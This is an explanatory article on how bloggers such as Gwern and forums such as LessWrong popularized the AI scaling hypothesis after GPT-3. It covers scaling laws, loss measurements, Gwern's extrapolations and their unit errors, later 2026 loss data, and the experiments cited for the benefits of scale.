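# How bloggers and LessWrong popularized the AI scaling hypothesis after GPT-3

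## GPT-3, the scaling laws and the people who debated them

The scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a suitable kind of neural network, they can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly by making the network larger and training it on more data. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. The idea behind the hypothesis is decades old, but it reached a much wider audience in 2020, when the company OpenAI published two papers on language models and a small circle of bloggers and forum writers began to argue over what the results implied. In January, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that language models' errors fall along smooth curves as the models grow. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model more than a hundred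 times the size of its predecessor, which could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples of each.

OpenAI's researchers did not claim in either paper that size alone would lead to AGI. Some bloggers drew that conclusion and others disputed it, and their arguments rely on a few technical terms.

### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. During training, the model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the token that really came next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. Because the text already contains the right token, nobody has to label anything, and developers can use as much of the internet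 as they can collect. They call this stage pretraining because further training for particular uses may follow.

Training lowers the model's loss. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit (0.69 nats) on it. At one eighth, the loss is 3 bits (2.08 nats), and the average over those two tokens is 2 bits. Researchers normally report the average over text that the model did not see in training. Some writers give the loss per character instead of per token, which makes the numbers much smaller because a token usually contains several characters. The average was 4.3 in the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used.

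Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for every token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

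In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. For parameters, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N₀ a constant. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A loss of 3 nats would fall to 2.85 after one doubling, 2.70 after two and 1.77 after ten, when the model is about a thousand times its original size. These points form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, which is why so much of the later argument was about whether such lines would bend. The returns diminish, since each doubling adds twice as many parameters as the last but lowers the loss by slightly less. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the gain as a few percent per doubling.

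### What the two papers reported

For the January paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of network behind all the GPT models. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the amount used ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team found that prediction error follows a separate power law for each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two are not in short supply.

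| Ingredient increased tenfold | Fitted exponent | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, with the best model size for each budget | 0.050 | 11% |

The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude, and the team saw no departure from it at the upper end. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with the dimensions of GPT-2. The type of network mattered somewhat, since LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. Many people concluded that design details matter little compared with size, at least within a good family of designs.

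The paper also recommended how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger, use only about twice as much text, and stop training well before the model has learned all it can. Model size should grow faster, even though data has the larger exponent in the table, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. This advice shaped GPT-3, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers published the "Chinchilla" laws, which recommended a different allocation.

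Kaplan and colleagues said they had no theory of why the laws held. They expected the curves to flatten eventually, because even a perfect predictor cannot be certain of the next word. They also noticed that the laws would eventually contradict each other. If developers followed the advice on allocating compute, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two curves cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. In January the team described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 came within a factor of three of it in compute. The straight line that impressed the essayists therefore stopped close to where the team thought it might bend.

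GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. GPT-2 had trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a crawl of the web down to 570 gigabytes and added books and Wikipedia, though the model trained on less than half of the filtered crawl. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, to see whether the trend reported in January would continue. It held for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. This confirmed what Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted beforehand, that a giant model would go on improving.

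People paid more attention, however, to how the model was used. Until then, getting a language model to do a particular job well usually meant fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labeled examples. With GPT-3, users could put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI called this few-shot learning. In one demonstration, the researchers gave GPT-3 a faulty English sentence with its correction, then asked it to correct more sentences. Most of its corrections were good, although it dropped the word "cheap" from a sentence about renting a house cheap. Its results on standard tests ranged from better than the best specialized systems to barely above chance. OpenAI described the ability as meta-learning, or learning how to learn, but left open whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognizes tasks from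 its training.

The paper only partly supports the idea that scale is enough. Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested adding goals learned from people, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) and images. The workshop participants were nevertheless struck that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

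### The writers and where they wrote

The most influential essayist was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer who publishes long, heavily annotated essays on his website. His commentary on GPT-3 first appeared in his newsletter, *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), and he later moved it to a separate page titled *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The newsletter had just reached its old host's limit of 5,000 subscribers, so the first audience was small. Gwern wrote the commentary partly because he was annoyed that machine learning researchers had, in his view, hardly noticed the GPT-3 paper.

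Gwern's essay mistakenly mixes units, which overstates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter, and the two figures come from different test texts. Estimates of how well humans predict text are usually given in bits per character, and GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is roughly 0.6 in that unit.

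Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, blogged on Tumblr and wrote detailed early criticism of the GPT-3 paper. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought the subject to readers with no background in machine learning through his blog, Slate Star Codex. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and on its sister site the Alignment Forum, where a more restricted membership discusses how to make advanced AI safe. Many users of both sites already regarded AGI as a possible catastrophe, and the hypothesis was directly relevant to how soon it might arrive.

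### Where the idea came from

None of these writers invented the scaling hypothesis. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that AI lacked hardware more than anything else. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and that AI instead needed a few theoretical breakthroughs.

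*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Moravec based his estimate on the retina, as he explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). The retina seems to process about ten images of a million points each per second, and a robot vision program needs some 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to do the same. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. This scaling rests on the large assumption that all nervous tissue does comparable work per unit of volume. The estimate also covers only the speed of the finished machine, not the computation needed to train it. If one counts an instruction as one operation, a computer of that speed would have needed about a century to train GPT-3.

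Gwern treated the forecast as vindicated because deep learning took off in the 2010s and GPT-3 arrived in 2020. The timing fits, and it supports the view that a lack of hardware had held the field back, but the field could have lacked ideas too.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers plan as though their computers will stay the same, so they build human knowledge into their programs to get a quick improvement. Then computation becomes much cheaper, and a general method of search or learning outperforms those programs, as happened in chess and Go. This history favors general methods over built-in human knowledge, but it does not settle whether the general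 methods of 2019 were already good enough to reach AGI.

Two people at OpenAI had acted on the idea before the evidence for it was available. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions describes Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, as an early advocate of scaling up models of this type, and credits Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research. Amodei left soon afterwards to found the rival company Anthropic with several of his co-authors. In remarks that Gwern quotes, Sutskever said that neural networks had long lacked data and compute, and that people had also lacked the conviction that existing methods would work with enough of both.

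### What "scaling hypothesis" means

People in the debate often used "scaling hypothesis" for different claims. The adjectives "weak" and "strong" add to the confusion because each writer used them differently.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's strong version of the hypothesis was that if people train ever larger networks of a design that scales, such as the transformer, "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". He expected this because, when the mixture of tasks is hard and varied enough, sophisticated behavior becomes the easiest way for a network to reduce its errors. His claim extended beyond text and prediction. He called GPT a big part of AGI but not the whole picture, and imagined a successor that would also learn from video and robotics and practice thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning. Progress through reinforcement learning after 2020 is therefore not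 by itself evidence against his claim.

Gwern ascribed the weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. On this view, researchers must still discover the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, and each module will work better at larger scale once they have it. Progress toward AGI would then depend on new inventions, whereas under the strong version it would depend mostly on money and chips. Gwern was interpreting DeepMind's approach from outside, and its researchers might not have accepted the label.

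Philosophers have since used "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) define the weak hypothesis as the claim that a model's error falls as a power law of compute, and the strong one as the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider the weak hypothesis testable but uninteresting on its own. They argue that the strong one cannot be refuted as it stands, because its supporters do not specify which abilities will appear or when. Gwern had already conceded much of this when he said he did not know what a still larger model would learn. His own version does predict a definite outcome, general intelligence, but it gives no model size or date, so supporters can always respond to a failure by calling for a larger model.

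Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, distinguished a weak and a strong scaling hypothesis in a 2020 forum thread. The weak hypothesis is that more data and a larger model will improve performance on an unsolved task, with some tuning but no fundamentally new algorithm. He thought few people would dispute it. The strong hypothesis is that there is a task, and a known architecture for it, that meet four conditions: solving the task would lead to AGI, the architecture is easy to enlarge, more data for the task is easy to get, and scaling up both would solve the task at a cost and within a time that are not absurd. Shah thought the hard part was finding the task. He credited OpenAI with showing that predicting language might be such a task, and suspected that other architectures would also have scaled on it, though less well.

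Below, "the scaling hypothesis" with no adjective means Gwern's strong version, which holds that once a scalable architecture exists, training ever larger networks on more data is enough for general intelligence to emerge. A "scaling law" is only a fitted formula like those Kaplan and colleagues published. The law could hold exactly and the hypothesis still be false if lower loss did not lead to general intelligence, or if reaching the necessary loss cost more than anyone could afford.

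## The argument that predicting text well enough requires understanding

A falling loss supports the scaling hypothesis only if the network also becomes more intelligent. Gwern expects that it will, based on an argument he calls the pretraining thesis. When people write, they rely on logic, cause and effect, and their knowledge of history and of how objects and other people behave, all of which leaves traces in the text. A network learning to predict that text picks up the easy regularities first, then can lower its loss only by learning harder ones, which eventually include reasoning. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern follows a network through its training and describes what it has learned at each level of loss.

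### What a network learns as its loss falls

Gwern gives the loss in bits per character because tokens do not correspond to anything intuitive. The figures come from watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time, and he offers them only as illustrations. A character takes up one byte, which has 256 possible values, so a model that guesses at random has a loss of log₂ 256, or 8 bits.

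| Bits per character | What the model has learned | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Random bytes |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur | Gibberish made of letters and digits |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plurals, punctuation | Correctly spelled nonsense |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other | Nonsense on a single topic |
| About 2 | How word order carries meaning | Sentences that make sense but may be false |
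| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people know when they predict text | Text like a person's |

The first three bits disappear almost at once, since every character in the training text is evidence about letter frequencies. Later improvements are smaller and take longer because the passages they depend on are rarer and the clues in those passages are further apart.

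Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Suppose one model has not learned anything about names and gender and gives "he" and "she" equal probability, while another always predicts "she". The first model has a loss of 1 bit on the pronoun and the second has none. The sentence is 73 characters long, so the average difference is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character (Gwern says "barely <0.02"). Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly changes the average loss. Contradictions across a longer passage change it even less. Gwern estimates that errors such as describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, or less than one avoidable bit in 10,000 characters.

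He estimates that at this stage a good model is still more than 0.4 bits per character worse than a person at predicting text. He thinks this gap contains everything the model fails to understand, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or what a dozen scheming dinner guests believe about one another, so the last bits are the most valuable. He compares them to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs. People differ mainly in rare and unfamiliar choices, but one bad choice among millions can put someone in jail.

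The figure for humans is much too uncertain to support the argument. Gwern quotes a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, which cites two older results. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of a text and estimated from their guesses that English contains 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. In 1996 a program that only counted sequences of characters reached 1.46. If the top of Shannon's range is right, less than 0.2 bits separate people from a program with no understanding. That fits Gwern's view that a small difference in prediction can reflect a large difference in intelligence. But Shannon's range is 0.7 bits wide, which is more than the gap Gwern wanted to explain.

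Low loss also does not necessarily show understanding. Gwern asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts the next character of every string as well as a person would. But loss is an average over many strings, and a model could reach 0.7 without matching people on each one. It might make up for weaker reasoning by remembering names, dates, quotations and legal boilerplate far better than anyone does. Avoiding one 50/50 guess in every 73 characters lowers the average loss by 0.014 bits per character, whether the model does it by understanding pronouns or by memorizing brand names. Gwern expected large networks to outgrow such shortcuts, but that is a separate claim about scale. At the time, nostalgebraist disputed the inference from loss to ability.

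*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It proves that if a compact GPT-type transformer predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss in nats). The theorem does not establish how often such sequences occur in ordinary text, so it shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct prediction, but it doesn't disprove the usual correlation between the two.

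Gwern himself found the thesis logically sound but had never found it convincing, because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Theorists already had algorithms that solve AI on paper, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, but running them would take a computer larger than the universe. The pretraining thesis could have been just as impractical. It describes what a model would be like at a very low loss but gives no reason to think that training will get there. Reasoning might leave such faint traces in text that a network would need more text than exists to learn it. The models might be far too small or need a different architecture to handle abstraction. They might also keep learning facts and surface patterns without ever learning anything deeper.

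GPT-3 persuaded him that none of this had happened. He even thought older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense. His evidence was that a model partway down the curve had gained useful abilities and that the curve had not bent. That evidence makes the obstacles less likely, but any of them could still have appeared further down the curve.

### Extrapolating to human level

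Gwern used a formula from the GPT-3 paper to see how much further down human performance might be. The formula is L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute multiplies the loss by 0.72, bringing it down to 1.24. Gwern gave this as the loss of a hypothetical GPT-4 if the curve held that long.

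He then guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's, which puts the human figure at about 0.86. Reaching it would take (1.734/0.86)^(1/0.048), or about 2.2 million, times as much compute as GPT-3 used.

Because the exponent is so large, the answer is extremely sensitive to the guessed human loss. The same formula gives about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute for a human loss of 1.0 and about 160 million times for a loss of 0.7.

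Gwern called his own extrapolation irresponsible, and his notes show little evidence for the guess. He found no measurement of how well people predict the web text that OpenAI used. On the One Billion Word benchmark, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43, compared with a human estimate of 12 that relied on heavy extrapolation. The natural logarithms of these figures give losses of 3.76 and 2.48, so GPT-2's loss was only about 1.5 times the human one. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them. OpenAI had put human perplexity at 1 to 2 without giving a source, and by that standard GPT-3 was already within the human range when given examples.

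He attached two dates to it:

- **2027**, if the largest training runs kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months. Gwern counted 22 doublings, or 6.3 years. A factor of 2.2 million is really about 21 doublings, which would take six years and end in mid-2026.
- **2038**, if the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months. Gwern put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million, so a model needing 2.2 million times the compute would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020. After 18 years of halving, the price would be about $1 billion.

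The 2027 date depends on how quickly developers increase their spending, whereas the 2038 date depends on how quickly the price falls to a sum Gwern considered affordable. He did not expect the 3.4-month doubling to last. He wrote that most people thought it would soon break down, and that a forecast like this one was a good reason to agree with them.

#### Checking the units

Gwern's claim that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss depends on the mixed units described earlier. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits (the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity of about 10), and the same loss is 2.30 in nats.

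His figure of 1.73 for GPT-3 comes from the formula above, and a comparison with the earlier scaling paper confirms that the formula is in nats. At 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in January 2020 predicts a loss of about 1.7 nats, and the GPT-3 formula gives 1.65. If the 1.65 were in bits, it would equal only 1.14 nats, far below the trend that OpenAI said GPT-3 had followed closely. The true drop is therefore about a quarter.

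Gwern's notes also contain results for both models on the same tests, which avoids comparing different texts. On Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, perplexity fell from 35.7 to 20.5, which lowers the loss by only 16%, far less than "halved" suggests. On LAMBADA without examples, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0, which lowers the loss by 49%, so "halved" is about right for that test.

The correction strengthens one part of Gwern's argument. He had asked what another 30% improvement would bring if a 50% improvement had already brought so much. In consistent units, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about 25% and the next thousandfold increase in compute would give 28%, so the next step would be at least as large as the one that had impressed him.

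Mixing tokens with characters is a more serious error. The ladder of abilities ends at 0.7 bits per character and the extrapolation ends at 0.86 nats per token, but Gwern treats both as human level. English text has roughly four characters to a token, so 0.86 nats per token is about 0.31 bits per character, less than half the figure on the ladder. GPT-3's loss, about 0.62 bits per character, was already slightly better than 0.7. GPT-3 had therefore reached human level by the ladder's standard, while the extrapolation said it needed 2.2 million times more compute. The texts differ too much for this to prove that GPT-3 predicted better than people, but it does mean that nobody could use the formula to tell when a model would reach the bottom of the ladder.

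#### How far the formula reaches

The extrapolation also goes far past the roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their compute law to break down. Gwern's hypothetical GPT-4 would use about 360 times that much compute, and his human-level model about 800,000 times as much. The formula has no lower limit, so with enough compute it gives a loss arbitrarily close to zero, although no model could predict every word a person will choose.

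It errs in the other direction by assuming that developers will keep training the way they did in 2020. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested that assumption by pairing published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each of those years. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models with different training data. Over the period, better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about one forty-fourth of the compute.

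Costs that halve every 16 months fall only about 23-fold in six years, and Gwern meant that rate to include cheaper hardware. His 2038 date may therefore be too late even if his other assumptions hold. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's total, and the gains may differ at full scale.

### Whether lower loss has brought more ability

Gwern did not claim to know what a model would be able to do at a loss of 1.24. In late 2020 he added that almost no researchers had publicly predicted which abilities would appear in larger models, or at what size. The thesis was that lower loss would bring more ability of some kind, and for years outsiders had little data from the leading companies to test it.

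That changed in November 2026, when OpenAI released the loss of its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained any further. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Compressors and predictors are equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model with a lower loss also produces a smaller file. Six years after Gwern's essay, a leading developer was defending much the same idea and proposing loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

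*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, uses results for 13 models from GPT-3.5 onward. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The paper fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At those rates, the models improved more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

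The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Ability kept rising, which is a problem for anyone who treats loss as a complete measure of intelligence. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that December. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

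Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, made a similar distinction between the two stages. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Raschka (2026), who writes textbooks on language models, wrote in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. Raschka still found it striking how well loss tracks the performance people perceive in practice.

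This is consistent with the claim that lower loss brings more ability, but it shows that ability can also improve a lot while loss barely changes.

Some of the flatness may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the file exactly as well as before will have an 11% higher loss per token, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. This could hide a real improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact. He also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

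Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* avoids several of these difficulties. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after its training period, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and then used the loss and release date to predict the finished model's score on Epoch's index. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens Ord's objection about code.

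At equal loss, newer models still gained 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (between 35% and 75%, given the uncertainty) came from something other than better prediction. The rest is consistent with the idea that lower loss brings ability. The study cannot establish cause, however, because models with lower loss also tend to be larger, and Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. He adds that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could, in principle, be arbitrarily capable.

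The new data predict particular abilities no better than Gwern's data did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

The chart also does not test the formula that Gwern extrapolated, because it plots loss against date rather than compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argued that the bend in early 2026 came after OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. gw did not claim to be certain, but called this the explanation that others have to beat. If it is right, the loss stayed flat because OpenAI was failing to train at a larger scale, not because scaling had stopped lowering the loss. Raschka asked for the same chart with training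 compute on the horizontal axis, which would help settle the question.

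## The claim that problems disappear as networks grow

Gwern was convinced partly by the falling loss and partly by what he calls the blessings of scale. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he argues that many familiar weaknesses of neural networks shrink or vanish when researchers enlarge the network and train it on a larger and more varied dataset. He contrasts deep learning, where "hard problems are easier to solve than easy problems", with most research, where small things are hard and large things are impossible.

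He describes three benefits of larger networks. Training becomes more stable, so it no longer breaks down partway through. The network does better on cases it never saw in training. Eventually it begins to learn from examples while in use, as GPT-3 seemed to do with the examples in its prompt. If the pattern is general, a weakness in today's network is poor evidence that AGI needs a new design, because a larger version may not have that weakness.

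### Four experiments behind the claim

Gwern lists more than twenty results, most of them in a few words each. Four of them show what the evidence was like.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real photographs. GAN training was notoriously fragile. The team raised the batch size, the number of images the networks process before each adjustment, from 256 to 2,048. Inception Score, a measure of how recognizable and varied the generated images are, rose by 46%. Widening the networks, which roughly doubled their parameters, added another 21%.

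But training also became less stable. It lasted the full million steps with the original batch size, but collapsed after about 732,000 with the largest and after about 295,000 in the wider networks. The second network had memorized its training images. It judged more than 98% of them correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. The team could prevent the collapse by constraining this network, but one such constraint lowered the Inception Score by 45%. They then switched from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million images, to one of 292 million. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps, and extra width that had not helped on ImageNet now improved the images. Gwern is therefore right that BigGAN became stable on a very large dataset, but enlarging the networks without adding data had made training less stable.

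In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels, to study generalization. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels, gave every agent the same amount of practice, and then tested it on new levels. Agents trained on few levels nearly always did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a threshold improved scores even on the training levels. The team also compared three sizes of one network, the largest with about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. The larger networks learned faster and generalized better, while a smaller, older design hardly learned at all.

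Gwern writes that agents trained on hundreds of levels learn each one individually, and that they begin to generalize when trained on thousands. The change is gradual, though. For CoinRun, one of the 16 games, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported that agents overfit substantially (did better on training levels than on new ones) with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still overfit somewhat with 16,000.

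Gwern's example of meta-learning outside language is OpenAI's robot hand, Dactyl. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a block and to manipulate a Rubik's cube. No simulation matches reality exactly, so the team randomly varied the simulation's physics, including the cube's size and weight and the strength of gravity, and automatically widened the ranges as the network improved. In the block task, a trial ended after 50 successful rotations or when the hand dropped the block. On the real hand, the median number of successes rose from 0.5 early in training to 11.5 after two weeks, and to 42 in the longest run, which had the widest variation. Longer training could account for some of this increase, but a network trained for the same two weeks with a narrower range of variation, set by the researchers,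 had a median of only 1. Each network had just ten trials, so the figures are rough, but the differences are large.

The network also adapted to the particular cube it was handling. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones took about 4. When the researchers erased its memory, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. They also trained a second, small network to read that memory. After the robot had handled a cube for a few seconds, this second network predicted with more than 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the robot's network to record the size. In the block task, this accuracy rose from 68% to 83% as the training became more varied.

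Gwern quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, who had seen similar behavior in other networks and thought it unavoidable in any system that has a memory and is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. But this is a narrow kind of meta-learning, since the robot hand was adjusting to the physics of one task, not learning a new one. It was also unreliable. The best network solved a fully scrambled cube in two of ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors and an ordinary program to work out the moves.

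The last example concerns image recognition. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, trained classifiers on 1.3 million, 14 million and 300 million labeled images and then retrained them briefly for other tasks. The largest classifier, with 928 million parameters, needed few examples for this retraining. Given five labeled pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it chose the right category 72% of the time, compared with 87.5% when it had the full training set. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects from odd angles and in unexpected places, it beat the previous best result by almost 25 percentage points.

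These gains depended on increasing network size, dataset size and training time together. Larger networks brought little benefit on the smallest dataset, and one small network could do worse after training on 300 million images than on 14 million. On the largest dataset, one network seemed to make no progress over eight GPU-weeks (a GPU-week is one graphics chip running for a week), but over eight GPU-months the progress was clear. Someone who had increased only one of the three, or stopped early, would have concluded that scale did not help. The team also had to redesign part of the network, replacing a standard component that worked badly at this size.

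Gwern says that larger networks are better if there is enough data and compute. But he compiled his list from successes, and researchers seldom publish attempts in which a larger network failed to help, so the list cannot show how often scale works. Procgen and BiT partly answer this objection. Both compared networks of different sizes under similar conditions, Procgen across 16 games and BiT across more than 20 image datasets, and the trend within each experiment does not depend on what Gwern selected. However, results from games and image recognition cannot establish that unrelated problems will disappear too.

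### How a general rule could replace memorization

Drawing on several lines of research, Gwern proposes that a large network contains a vast number of smaller models, each a different way of predicting the data, and that its output is something like their average. Many sub-models fit accidents in the training data, but they fit different accidents, so their errors tend to cancel out, leaving whatever the simpler solutions have in common. This would explain why a network with far more parameters than it needs does not simply overfit.

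The simplest solution a network can learn is sometimes wrong. Sub-models that memorize examples or rely on superficial clues improve fastest early in training and take up the least room in the network. Gwern sums this up as "neural nets are lazy". If data is scarce or training is short, the network ends up relying on these shortcuts.

He uses addition to explain what changes when there is more data. A network could memorize sums in a lookup table, or it could learn a method for adding. A table of every sum of two numbers needs 10,000 entries if the numbers go up to 99, a million if they go up to 999, and 10 billion if they go up to 99,999. It grows a hundredfold with each extra digit. The method taught in schools needs the same 200 facts however long the numbers are, one for every pair of digits with and without a carry, plus a rule for moving from right to left.

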